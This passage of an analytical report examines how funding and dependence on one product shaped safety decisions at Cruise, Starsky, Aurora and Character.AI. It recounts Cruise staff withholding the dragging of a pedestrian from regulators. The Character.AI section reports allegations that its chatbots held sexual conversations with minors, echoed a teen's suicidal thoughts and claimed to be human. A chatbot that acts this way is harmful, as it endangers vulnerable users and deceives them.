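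Waymo had both secure funding and a technical lead, so comparing it with Uber cannot show which mattered more. A well-funded unit that was far behind its rivals would be a better test. Having both was not enough to ensure safe decisions at Waymo, which resumed freeway driving in 2026 before its cars could reliably recognise a closed lane.

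## Cruise: investor money tied to a driverless launch

General Motors (GM) bought the self-driving startup Cruise in 2016 and kept it as a separate company in San Francisco. Two years later, the Vision Fund of the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise. It would pay more than half of that only when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use without a driver. Cruise missed its first launch date by more than two years and made its worst decisions after SoftBank had left, although tying so much money to a launch would seem to encourage rushing.

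### The 2018 contract

According to General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2018), SoftBank would pay $900 million at closing for 10.9% of Cruise, while GM put in $1.1 billion. A second SoftBank payment of $1.35 billion would raise its stake to 19.6%.

GM Cruise Holdings' *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2018) sets the terms of the second payment. Once Cruise was ready to deploy fully driverless cars commercially, it had three business days to notify SoftBank, which then normally had 50 days to pay. If SoftBank missed the deadline, it would lose its veto over certain company decisions while it owed the money. If it still hadn't paid 15 days later, the annual return on its shares would fall from 7% to 3.5%. The second payment would buy shares at about $1,515 each, compared with $1,000 for the first.

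The contract set no deadline for the launch. Cruise could tell SoftBank up to 120 days ahead that it expected to be ready, as long as it made the forecast in good faith, and a wrong forecast would not breach the contract. The second payment had two listed conditions, neither of which concerned how safely the cars drove: the US government had to clear the foreign investment, and no law or official order could prohibit the deal.

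SoftBank had little power to hurry Cruise directly. It got one of six board seats, and for seven years it could not sell its stake to an outsider without GM's consent. *SoftBank Will Invest $2.25 Billion in GM's Self-Driving Car Unit Cruise* (Korosec, 2018) quotes a SoftBank partner describing those seven years as "a runway for this technology". GM put more stress on speed. In its investor presentation, *Advancing Toward a Self-Driving Future* (General Motors, 2018), the slide listing the terms was headed "Focused on maximizing speed of development". The heading shows what GM thought investors wanted to hear, but it is weak evidence of how Cruise managed its engineers.

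### Why investors pay in stages

Founders usually know much more about a project's progress than their investors do, and they may want to continue with it after the investors would have stopped. Economists call the resulting losses *agency costs*. An investor who pays in stages can reassess the project before each payment and stop funding it. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) studied 794 venture-funded companies and found that investors checked on them more often in industries with fewer physical assets and more research spending, where agency costs should be highest. A self-driving startup fits that description well because its value is mostly in unfinished software.

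A tranche gives the investor less freedom than a new funding round, because the two sides have already agreed on the price. In return, the company knows what it must do to get the money. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) examined 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms. The median commitment was $4.5 million per round, and the median payment at closing was $3.6 million. The contracts often tied money or control to results that both sides could observe and an outsider could verify. Investors who controlled the votes and the board were also more likely to tie later payments to milestones. SoftBank had a milestone without that control, so it had less influence over Cruise than a typical venture investor would have.

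Paying in stages has drawbacks too. In the model in Roth's *Flexibility Versus Agency* (2018), a company that raises more of its money at the start can run its project more cheaply, but the agency problems are larger and the investor loses the chance to wait for news. If the founders are too optimistic, the best way to stage the money depends on how precise that news is. The first driverless launch gives investors precise news about whether the cars can complete a trip, but very little about rare accidents.

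### What a launch milestone rewards

A launch is easy to verify, which makes it a convenient condition for payment in a contract. But the company receives the same amount whether its cars passed demanding tests or barely passed easy ones, and every extra month of testing delays the payment.

A launch milestone is most dangerous at a company that has no other source of cash. If capital costs a company 10% a year, receiving $1.35 billion a month late costs it about $11 million. A company with a rich parent can easily bear that to avoid a serious crash. For a startup with ten weeks of runway, the same delay could decide whether it survives.

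An investor could instead pay when an independent assessor confirms that the cars have met a safety standard that both sides agreed on before testing began. This is difficult mainly because serious accidents are rare. If accidents happen at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A fleet that has driven five million miles without injuring a pedestrian could still injure one about every 1.7 million miles. No investor could wait for enough miles to prove that deaths were rare. The standard would also have to include staged emergencies that test, for example, whether a car stays still when someone is trapped underneath it.

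The investor could pay part of the money when the company completed the tests, whatever the result, so that a failed test would not leave it unable to pay its staff. The investor could hold back another part for a year after launch and keep it if the company concealed an accident. The contract would have to specify the roads, hours and weather for the tests, or the company could drive its test miles on quiet streets. The investor would also have to value safety work, and the founder of Starsky, a driverless-truck company, later complained that investors gave safety little credit.

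### A late launch and a missing payment

GM expected the 2018 investments to take Cruise to large-scale commercial service from 2019, according to General Motors' *SoftBank Vision Fund to Invest $2.25 Billion in GM Cruise* (2018). Demaitre (2022) reported in *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles* that Cruise put off the launch because of safety and regulatory concerns. Cruise delayed even though $1.35 billion depended on the launch, which is evidence that the money did not override every other consideration. The evidence would be stronger if Cruise had clearly had a choice, but its cars may not have been good enough to launch in 2019. Cruise may also have depended less on this money because it had other investors, who put in $2.75 billion in April 2021.

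In late January 2022, Cruise began giving members of the public free rides in San Francisco without a safety driver. Kyle Vogt, its co-founder and interim chief executive, announced the milestone on 1 February.

This was a generous interpretation of commercial deployment. Four weeks later, the California Public Utilities Commission (2022) gave Cruise a deployment permit that covered only cars with a driver. Cruise did not start charging for driverless rides until June, according to a review Cruise (2024) filed with the commission. The contract required Cruise to be ready to launch, not to have paying customers, so its claim was probably valid. But a company that badly needed the money could have used the same wording to claim a payment for a demonstration.

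The milestone might have influenced the date of those first rides, but no public evidence shows that Cruise cut its testing short to reach it. Cruise had also just changed its chief executive, which could have affected the timing. And it was not short of money. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said at the time that Cruise had strong backing and did not plan to raise more from the capital markets soon (Lee and Jin, 2022, *Cruise to raise $1.35 billion from SoftBank as it readies robotaxis*).

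SoftBank never made the second payment. GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and invested the $1.35 billion itself, according to General Motors' *GM Announces Additional Investment in Cruise* (2022). GM signed the deal on 17 March, so SoftBank's 50 days had probably not run out. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that SoftBank had invested about $300 million on top of its first $900 million, so it made a profit of roughly 75% in under four years. SoftBank also had reason to want cash, because it was heavily in debt and the Vision Fund's technology investments had lost $25 billion in value.

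Cruise's parent company replaced the missing payment within weeks, so Cruise did not depend on the tranche to stay open. The tranche also cannot explain what Cruise did in 2023, because after the buyout Cruise no longer had a payment from SoftBank to earn.

Cruise's employees still had a large financial stake in one product. Vogt's predecessor, Dan Ammann, had lost the job after pushing to list Cruise on the stock market, partly so that employees could sell their shares. GM ruled out a listing but offered to buy employees' shares at regular intervals for their current market value. According to General Motors (2022), the programme covered share awards worth about $4 billion. Employees could now sell their shares without waiting for a listing, but the value of those shares depended on Cruise's progress rather than GM's truck sales.

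### Expansion in 2023

GM spoke of Cruise bringing in $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade, according to *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO* (Hetzner, 2022). In December 2022, Cruise (2022) asked the California commission for permission to expand its driverless service. It was also pursuing business in Phoenix and Austin and had explored Nashville, Japan and Dubai, while Waymo was adding cities more slowly. In its annual report for 2022, GM said that Cruise wanted to deliver its services "as soon as possible" but that safety would remain "the gating metric".

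In August 2023, the commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet in the city. Cruise's managers therefore knew by autumn that California could withdraw permission it had already granted.

### The crash and what Cruise told people

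On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman at a San Francisco crossing, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet before it detected interference with one of its tyres and stopped.

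Cruise had not caused the first collision, and the sequence of events was unusual, so it is hard to say whether a few more months of testing would have revealed the fault. Cruise's behaviour over the next day is easier to judge, because the law firm it hired to investigate, Quinn Emanuel, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents.

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer posted on an internal channel that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise began to brief officials that day. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". But Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the whole incident and to explain the dragging only if someone asked.

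| Audience | What Cruise showed or said | Whether Cruise pointed out the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Played the full video over a poor connection | No |
| NHTSA (federal regulator) | Played the full video, which kept freezing or going blank; sent a copy within hours | No |
| California DMV | Probably tried to play the full video, but investigators could not confirm which version | No |
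| City transport, police and fire officials | Played the full video several times without trouble | No, but officials saw it and asked questions |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Phoned on 3 October; sent the full video on 19 October | No, not even in its written answers |
| Journalists | Showed a clip that ended at the moment of impact | No |

Cruise's communications staff also gave journalists false information, telling them that the car had stopped completely as soon as it hit the woman. They kept saying this for hours after senior leaders had discussed the dragging. Early news reports had wrongly blamed Cruise for the whole accident, and its executives were determined to correct them. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". The executives worried about the headlines partly because Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco.

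Cruise's leaders centralized control and narrowed their focus, as the theory of threat rigidity predicts. Vogt insisted on approving every video and press statement. The leaders were so intent on proving that the Nissan had hit the woman first that they neglected what their own car had done next.

On the afternoon of 3 October, the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it had fixed the fault. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the evidence did not justify it, given the fleet's overall record, and the cars kept running for another three weeks. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. The argument had some merit, because Cruise's cars had previously driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But the known fault could cause a car to drag another person,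 and the two executives who overruled the teams were also responsible for the company's growth.

### Suspension and penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying that Cruise had not told it about the dragging and that the department had found out from another agency. Within days, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars in every city. In November, it recalled 950 of its driving systems and said its new software would have kept the car still. By late January, Vogt and 11 employees connected with the briefings had left, and Cruise had cut 24% of its staff.

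Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find evidence that Cruise had deliberately misled them. That finding deserves some doubt, because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview any of the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine as part of a deal with the Justice Department to avoid prosecution.

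Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. The California commission could have fined it another $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024), but Cruise offered $75,000 and they settled on $112,500. These penalties add up to about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a company that investors had valued in the billions. Losing the permit was far more expensive, since it ended Cruise's driverless service in the city where it had started. The survival motive should have made Cruise especially careful to be open with the DMV, but its leaders seem to have seen bad publicity as the more immediate danger.

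### GM stops funding Cruise

GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding robotaxis. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. GM had already invested more than $10 billion and had looked for outside investors without finding a deal it liked, its finance chief said in remarks quoted by S&P Global. GM moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance for ordinary cars.

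GM did not list the crash among its reasons, but the crash probably contributed. Cruise lost its permit and most of its leaders because of it while Waymo continued to grow, which made catching up more expensive. The decision hardly affected GM itself. General Motors' *GM releases full-year and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025) reports a charge of $0.5 billion for the decision, in a year when GM's adjusted profit before interest and tax was $14.9 billion.

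Cruise was financed like a division of GM but mostly behaved like a one-product firm. GM's money protected it from the cash shortage that would have made SoftBank's milestone dangerous. However, Vogt described Cruise as "an independent company working alongside GM", and Quinn Emanuel agreed that it largely operated independently. Cruise's own executives decided what to tell officials and whether to keep the cars running. Their jobs and shares depended on robotaxis, and they had much less reason than GM's executives to worry about damage to the reputation of GM's other cars.

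The case therefore gives some support to the view that dependence on one product weakens caution, if we judge dependence by the people making the decisions rather than by the parent company's accounts. The support is limited because Vogt's attitude to regulators and the race with Waymo could also explain much of what happened, and because Waymo expanded more slowly even though its managers also depended on robotaxis.

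GM could have imposed more caution, since it appointed most of Cruise's board and paid most of its bills. It took closer control only after the DMV suspended the permit, when GM's top lawyer, Craig Glidden, became one of Cruise's two presidents. GM could give up robotaxis more easily than a company with no other product, but it waited until 14 months after the crash to do so and gave only commercial reasons.

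## Driverless trucks: Starsky and Aurora

Starsky Robotics and Aurora each set out to build a single product, trucks that could drive on highways with nobody inside. Neither had a parent company to pay for more testing, but Aurora had far more money. Starsky raised about $21 million between its founding in 2015 and its closure in 2020, according to Crowe's *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (2020). Aurora expected to use $190 million to $220 million a quarter in 2026, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). At that rate, Aurora would use the equivalent of Starsky's total funding in about ten days.

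### Starsky's safety engineering

Starsky used its software only to drive the truck on the highway, while a remote driver watched by video. The remote driver took over for the last miles of a delivery.

According to Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, Starsky's co-founder and chief executive, the company worked mainly on safety engineering from September 2017 to June 2019. Its engineers documented the conditions in which the truck would fail and how severe each failure would be. They then measured how often those conditions occurred, to estimate how likely the truck was to hurt someone. After building a backup system, they tested the truck until something failed, fixed the fault and started again.

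Suppose that the video link dropped once every 10,000 miles, and that one dropped link in 1,000 led to a crash. That would mean one crash every ten million miles. A backup that stopped the truck safely 99 times out of 100 would cut the rate to one every billion miles, but only if the backup and the main system failed independently. If one electrical fault could disable both, the true risk would be much higher. Testing to failure can reveal such shared faults, which engineers may miss when they review the design.

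In June 2019, a Starsky truck drove about nine miles on a Florida highway with nobody inside. The company had made an unmanned run on a closed road the year before. Gizmodo Australia describes Starsky as the first company to run an unmanned semi-trailer truck on a public highway. The company had fitted only three trucks with self-driving equipment.

Seltz-Axmacher later put the chance of a fatal accident on the nine-mile Florida run at one in a million, or one every nine million miles, according to SlashGear's *Driverless truck startup Starsky Robotics folds CEO shares tough autonomy home truths*. American trucks drive roughly 300 billion miles a year, and Seltz-Axmacher puts deaths in truck accidents at 4,000 a year, or one death every 75 million miles. If his estimate for the run was accurate rather than a cautious upper limit, the run was about eight times as dangerous per mile as ordinary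 trucking.

That is a very small risk for one demonstration. But a fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 225,000 miles a year, would have about five fatal accidents a year at the same rate. After almost two years of safety work, Starsky still had a lot to do before it could run a driverless business.

### Why Starsky ran out of money

Starsky's $20 million funding round failed in November 2019. The company sent most of its employees home without pay and tried to sell itself, but found no buyer and closed in March 2020.

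FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky’s failure* reports that Seltz-Axmacher thought investors placed little value on the safety work because it was "invisible". Investors expect founders to lie, he wrote, so they had no reason to believe the one-in-a-million estimate. If they did not know how hard an unmanned run was, they also could not tell whether a rival might manage one the following week. Trucks that could sometimes change lanes on their own impressed them more, although making such a feature reliable might take 10 to 1,000 times as much work.

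Journalists were not very interested either. In December 2018, Starsky published a detailed assessment of its own safety and offered the story to a reporter, who wrote mostly about the remote driving.

The argument makes economic sense because investors, like customers, will only pay for safety they can see. A credible outside assessor could help them see it, but a nine-mile run was too short to show much about rare accidents.

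Seltz-Axmacher, however, blamed the failure on "timing, more than anything else", not mainly on safety. Trucking had been in a recession for about 18 months, and disappointing stock-market listings by Uber, Lyft and WeWork had put investors off technology companies. Self-driving software had also progressed more slowly than investors had hoped. Overdrive's *‘Venture capital is a little fickle’* adds that the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays hindered the search for money or a buyer.

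Investors also disliked Starsky's business model, a problem that even a perfectly safe truck would not have solved. The company wanted to operate trucks itself, which would bring lower profit margins than selling software. Seltz-Axmacher admitted it had taken him "way too long" to realise that investors would prefer a smaller business with a 90% margin to one five times the size with a 50% margin.

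Starsky's earlier fundraising is also evidence against safety work as the main cause. The company raised $16.5 million in March 2018, about six months after it began concentrating on safety. The investors may not have known how long the work would take, but the new priority did not stop them from investing.

Seltz-Axmacher also had a stake in how Starsky's failure was explained. The founder of a failed company may find it easier to say that investors undervalued its caution than to concede that they were right about its business. He was still trying to sell Starsky's assets, including its patents, when he published his account, so he had a financial reason to praise the technology. His admission about profit margins is more credible because it does not flatter him.

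The safety work and the bad timing may be connected. Starsky spent almost two years on safety and then needed new money just as investors were losing interest in driverless vehicles. A company with enough money for several years could have waited for the market to recover, but Starsky could not, even though it had just completed a run that no rival had matched.

Starsky's behaviour is evidence that a small company with one product will not always skimp on testing. But its closure suggests that such companies may not last long enough to benefit from their caution. Starsky may not be typical, since few failed startups describe their testing in public.

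### Aurora's launch dates and its cash

When Aurora went public in 2021, it planned to launch driverless trucks in late 2023. It later moved the date to the end of 2024, and then to April 2025. At the last postponement, it expected to spend $175 million to $185 million a quarter and had enough money to last well into 2026, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*. At that rate, four more months without a launch cost around $240 million, over ten times what Starsky raised in total.

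Aurora met the April 2025 date. It began with one truck between Dallas and Houston and added more trucks and routes over the following months. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that its trucks had passed 100,000 driverless miles by early October and had started driving the 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso.

Later dates also slipped a little. TipRanks' *Aurora Innovation’s Earnings Call Progress Amid Challenges* reports that Aurora's approval for driverless trips in bad weather was postponed to January 2026. Aurora also planned to launch a new fleet in the second quarter of 2026 but launched it in late July, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

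| Date | Aurora's plans | Money available |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Launch postponed to April 2025 | Enough to last well into 2026 |
| October 2025 | New fleet due in the second quarter of 2026 | $1.6 billion, enough to last into the second half of 2027 |
| May 2026 | New fleet still due by the end of June | Nearly $1.3 billion |
| July 2026 | New fleet launched about three weeks late | Nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments |

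At each of these dates, Aurora had enough cash to last at least a year. In terms of the earlier break-even example, a few more months of testing added very little to its risk of closure. Its delays therefore fit the theory that a single-product firm with plenty of cash will protect its future by waiting.

They are not strong evidence for it, though. Aurora may have had to postpone the launch because its trucks could not yet do the job. It also differs from Starsky in size and in when it needed money, so runway is only one possible reason it survived its delays.

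Aurora's runway also depends on what investors think of its progress. In the first quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $1 million and an operating loss of $244 million. In the second quarter, its operations used $225 million in cash, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). Yet its cash and short-term investments hardly fell, so it must have raised money, probably by selling new shares. Aurora can sell shares on the stock market a few at a time, whereas Starsky had to persuade a few venture investors to fund a whole round.

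### The safety case as a release gate

Aurora's main release gate is its *safety case*, a structured argument that a truck is safe enough to drive on public roads without a human driver. Engineers divide that overall claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. One claim might be that the truck will stop safely if a sensor fails, and the evidence might come from tests on a closed track. Aurora "closes" the case when it judges that it has enough evidence for every claim.

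A safety case covers a particular kind of truck in particular conditions, so Aurora needs new evidence when it changes either. In October 2025, Aurora (2025) said that its new trucks would haul freight without an observer once it had closed a safety case for them. By May 2026, it was testing their hardware on roads, on a track and in a laboratory. It was also preparing its software to drive in heavier rain and through more complicated roadworks.

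Aurora needs this kind of argument because its driving record is still too short to prove much. By April 2026, its trucks had driven 370,000 driverless miles without a collision that Aurora attributed to its own system. The true rate of such collisions could still be as high as about one every 120,000 miles, by the formula used for Cruise's milestone. The record is even weaker evidence about deaths, since ordinary trucks average about 75 million miles per death. Aurora also decides which collisions to attribute to its system.

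A safety case is a weaker release gate if the company that wants to launch also decides when the case is complete. At the end of March 2026, Aurora approved driverless trips between Dallas and Laredo less than six weeks after it began supervised runs there. The software might have worked well on the new route because Aurora had long used it on Texas highways, or the standard for approval might have become easier to meet. Outsiders would have to examine the evidence behind the approval to know which.

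Even so, a written safety case makes a rushed launch harder to hide inside the company. Uber's ATG had no formal safety plan, so its managers could remove the second operator without first showing that the cars would still be safe enough. With a safety case, an engineer can point to a claim that lacks evidence, but someone still needs the authority to delay the launch until the evidence exists.

### PACCAR's request for an observer

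In May 2025, a few weeks after the launch, PACCAR asked Aurora to put a person behind the wheel. PACCAR builds Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks and had supplied the ones Aurora was using. An observer had already been riding in the back on some trips, and Aurora agreed to move that person to the front seat. Kalkine's *Why Aurora Innovation, Inc. (AUR) Went Down Today* reports that Aurora's shares fell 6.27% the following Monday.

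Aurora said that PACCAR was worried about prototype parts in its trucks, and that the trucks did not need an observer to be safe. The software still did all the driving, so Aurora kept counting the miles as driverless. Most people, however, would probably expect a driverless truck to have an empty driver's seat.

The risk of reputation spillover helps to explain PACCAR's caution. PACCAR is a diversified firm that sells many other trucks, so a few more months with an observer would cost it almost nothing, while a fatal crash in one of its trucks could damage its reputation with all its customers. Aurora, which had a single product, had to go along with PACCAR. PACCAR stepped in within weeks of the launch, much sooner than General Motors did at Cruise.

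A partner like PACCAR has an advantage over an internal safety team because its staff will not lose their jobs if the product fails. The partner can also refuse to supply more trucks. A young company may find that threat hard to ignore, especially if few manufacturers make a truck it can use.

But PACCAR could impose its condition only on its own trucks. Aurora bought trucks from another manufacturer, International, and had the engineering company Roush fit them with Aurora's system. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* describes the purchase as a step towards operating without a person in the cab. PACCAR's request delayed such operation by more than a year, but Aurora never had to convince PACCAR that an observer was unnecessary. The two companies kept working together on a later generation of trucks.

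If the prototype parts were the problem, Aurora's switch to a truck without them was sensible, and Aurora had to complete a new safety case for that truck. But a company could also switch trucks to escape a partner whose doubts were better founded. A partner's condition works best as a check when every other available partner, or a regulator, would insist on it too.

Other partners have reasons to want an earlier launch. When Aurora published its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter*, it had already committed its trucking capacity through the third quarter of 2026, although the new fleet was not yet on the road. In April, the trucking company Hirschbach signed a preliminary agreement for 500 trucks, with deliveries to begin in 2027. A serious crash would hurt these customers too, but they have made plans that depend on Aurora's schedule.

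### Pressure to expand in late 2026

Aurora expected to have about ten driverless trucks at the end of 2025 and more than 200 at the end of 2026. It forecast 2026 revenue of $14 million to $16 million but earned only about $3 million in the first half, so it has to expand quickly in the second half to meet its forecast.

Public targets can create some of the same pressure as Cruise's milestone payment. If Aurora missed one, its share price could fall and it would get less money for each new share it sold, although it would not lose a particular payment. Kerrisdale Capital, an investment firm that had bet against Aurora's shares, warned that the company would keep selling new shares for a decade before reaching "a dead end", according to Stocktwits' *Short Position Revealed!*. Kerrisdale stood to profit if other investors believed the warning, but its point about Aurora's dependence on new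 money is fair.

In November 2026, after Aurora's share price fell 13%, the law firm Bleichmar Fonti & Auld advertised an investigation on behalf of shareholders in its *AUR Stock Drop Notice* (2026). Law firms often publish such notices after a sharp fall, so this one is not evidence that Aurora did anything wrong. Aurora had over $1 billion in the middle of the year, so it was in no immediate danger of closing. But a long fall in its share price would make further delays harder to afford while it was trying to put twenty times as many trucks on the road.

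## Character.AI compared with chatbots at Google and Meta

Unlike a driverless-truck company, a chatbot developer can usually release its product whenever it likes. Google had a capable chatbot by 2020 but kept it from the public for about three years. Two of the researchers who built it left to found Character.AI, which had no other product, and released a similar chatbot in less than a year. But companies with several products are not always more careful. Google changed its policy once a rival threatened its search engine, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, approved rules that let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children.

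### Why Google held back

Google's first large conversational model was Meena, which *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) compared with older chatbots such as Cleverbot. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, had started the work as a side project. Google announced Meena without a public demonstration and said it was still weighing the risks and benefits of releasing it.

Its successor was LaMDA, which had up to 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *LaMDA* (2022) reports that making the model larger improved its conversation quality but did less for its safety and factual accuracy. Google's researchers got better results by training a classifier on a small set of human ratings and using it to filter out unsafe replies. They described this as promising but not a complete solution, so Google had a technical reason to wait.

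Noam Shazeer worked on LaMDA with De Freitas and had helped invent the design behind most language models. He told a16z, a venture firm that had invested in Character.AI, that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He and De Freitas therefore decided to found a startup and "maximally accelerate". In another interview, quoted in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company, Shazeer said the choice depended on "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain".

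Shazeer was describing reputation spillover. He was promoting a startup that had chosen to move quickly, but he had little reason to invent Google's caution. According to Futurism, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had cited safety concerns when it declined to release the pair's chatbot. Google could have been worried about both safety and its reputation, because a chatbot that gave dangerous advice would hurt its users and Google's name. But a company mainly worried about its users would presumably have stayed cautious when a rival launched first.

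Kentucky argues in its complaint that Character.AI's founders ignored a clear warning. In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA seemed to be sentient. According to Kentucky, Google then decided not to release LaMDA, and the founders left afterwards. This order of events is wrong, because the founders had started Character.AI in November 2021. However, they knew about the controversy when they launched their product three months after it.

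The founders' departure also complicates any comparison between Google and Character.AI. They wanted to release a chatbot quickly, left because of Google's caution, and built one at Character.AI. The company may have moved fast as much because of who founded it as because it had only one product.

### Character.AI's product and finances

Character.AI opened its website to the public on 16 September 2022 and released a phone app the following May. Users talk to characters based on celebrities, fictional heroes or their own ideas, and can create characters for others to use. By August 2025, the service had more than 100 million characters, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. Some came from children's programmes such as *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*.

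At launch, Character.AI relied on users to give their own date of birth, so a child could enter a false one. It had filters for harmful content and notices that the characters were not real. Kentucky alleges that the filters worked badly, that characters sometimes contradicted the notices by claiming to be human, and that nobody warned parents about sexual or violent conversations. The state has not yet proved these claims. The lack of age checks is easier to confirm, because the company announced an age-assurance system only in October 2025.

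Character.AI depended on one product. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). It later sold subscriptions for $9.99 a month and, from mid-2025, advertising, both of which gave it a reason to keep people talking longer.

Character.AI's revenue never came close to covering its costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that chief executive Colin Adams gave to a bankruptcy court. In 2024, the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing, while its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. It had raised $193 million before Google rescued it that year, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. That sum would have paid for about 14 months of computing at the 2024 rate, not counting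 salaries.

A shortage of cash could therefore have discouraged the company from adding protections that drove users away. It is a weaker explanation for the early launch. Shazeer said the plan had been to build the product and "launch as fast as we can", and nothing in his account suggests that the founders would have tested for longer with more money. Launching early did help them raise money, however, because investors could see how popular the product was when they put in $150 million about six months later.

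### The lawsuits

Families began to sue Character.AI two years after it launched. The Kentucky Attorney General summarises their claims and adds the state's own.

| Filed | Plaintiff | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Florida | Megan Garcia, mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 | Chatbots drew him into romantic and sexual conversations and echoed his suicidal thoughts |
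| December 2024, Texas | Two families | Minors harmed themselves after using the app |
| September 2025, Colorado | Parents of Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13 | Chatbots formed a bond with her and held sexual conversations with her |
| September 2025, Colorado and New York | Two other families | The app exposed children to sexual conversations |
| January 2026, Kentucky | The state | The company and its founders put growth ahead of children's safety and misled the public |

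*60 Minutes* reported that Juliana had mentioned 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help. If that is accurate, the company lacked a safeguard that would not have required new AI research, since software can recognise many direct statements about suicide. Deciding whom to alert is harder, especially when the company does not know a user's real age.

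The most important ruling came in Garcia's case in May 2025. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech. Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to accept that "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability went ahead against Character.AI, its founders and Google. She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and all the claims against Google's parent, Alphabet.

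The ruling did not establish that the chatbots had caused Sewell's death, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury examined the evidence. The terms are not public. A settlement may reflect the strength of the families' claims, the cost of a trial or the publicity it would bring.

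### Google's deal with its former employees

Google rehired Shazeer, De Freitas and dozens of their colleagues in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology, in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round. Character.AI kept its chatbot but stopped developing its own models and switched to free ones such as Meta's Llama. Fortune (2024) noted that other large companies had also absorbed AI startups without buying them.

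After the deal, Character.AI's founders and investors had less to lose if the company closed, because the investors had already made a large profit and the founders had new jobs at Google. The founders still faced lawsuits in their own names. The deal cannot explain the product's original design or the two deaths, because they came before it.

It also gave Google the team and the technology without putting Google's name on the chatbot. After the ruling in Garcia's case, a Google spokesperson quoted by the Free Speech Center said that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app. Garcia's lawyers argued that Google was partly responsible because engineers had first built the underlying model at Google and Character.AI ran on Google's cloud service. Goldman explains in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that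 the judge let this argument go forward by treating Google as the alleged maker of a component.

### Limits on teenagers, then bankruptcy

After the first lawsuits, Character.AI added more heavily filtered characters for teenagers, limits on romantic conversations, reminders of time spent and reports for parents. Karandeep Anand, its chief executive at the time, said the company had lost much of its under-18 audience because of these changes, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

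In October 2025, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended conversation a day and said it would bar them from it entirely by 25 November. To find minors who lied about their age, it planned to analyse users' behaviour and, if necessary, ask for a face scan or an identity document. Researchers for *60 Minutes* still got access with a false age, though they may have done so before the ban took full effect.

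Character.AI was losing millions of dollars a month when it decided to ban children from its chatbots. In Ohlrogge's study of polluting companies, by contrast, violations rose as money ran out. Character.AI may have acted to survive, because another death might have closed the company. Outside pressure could also explain the decision, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) points to lawmakers and a series of lawsuits. These explanations overlap, because lawsuits and new laws were among the most likely causes of a shutdown. The company acted three years after launch, and only once the harm had become public.

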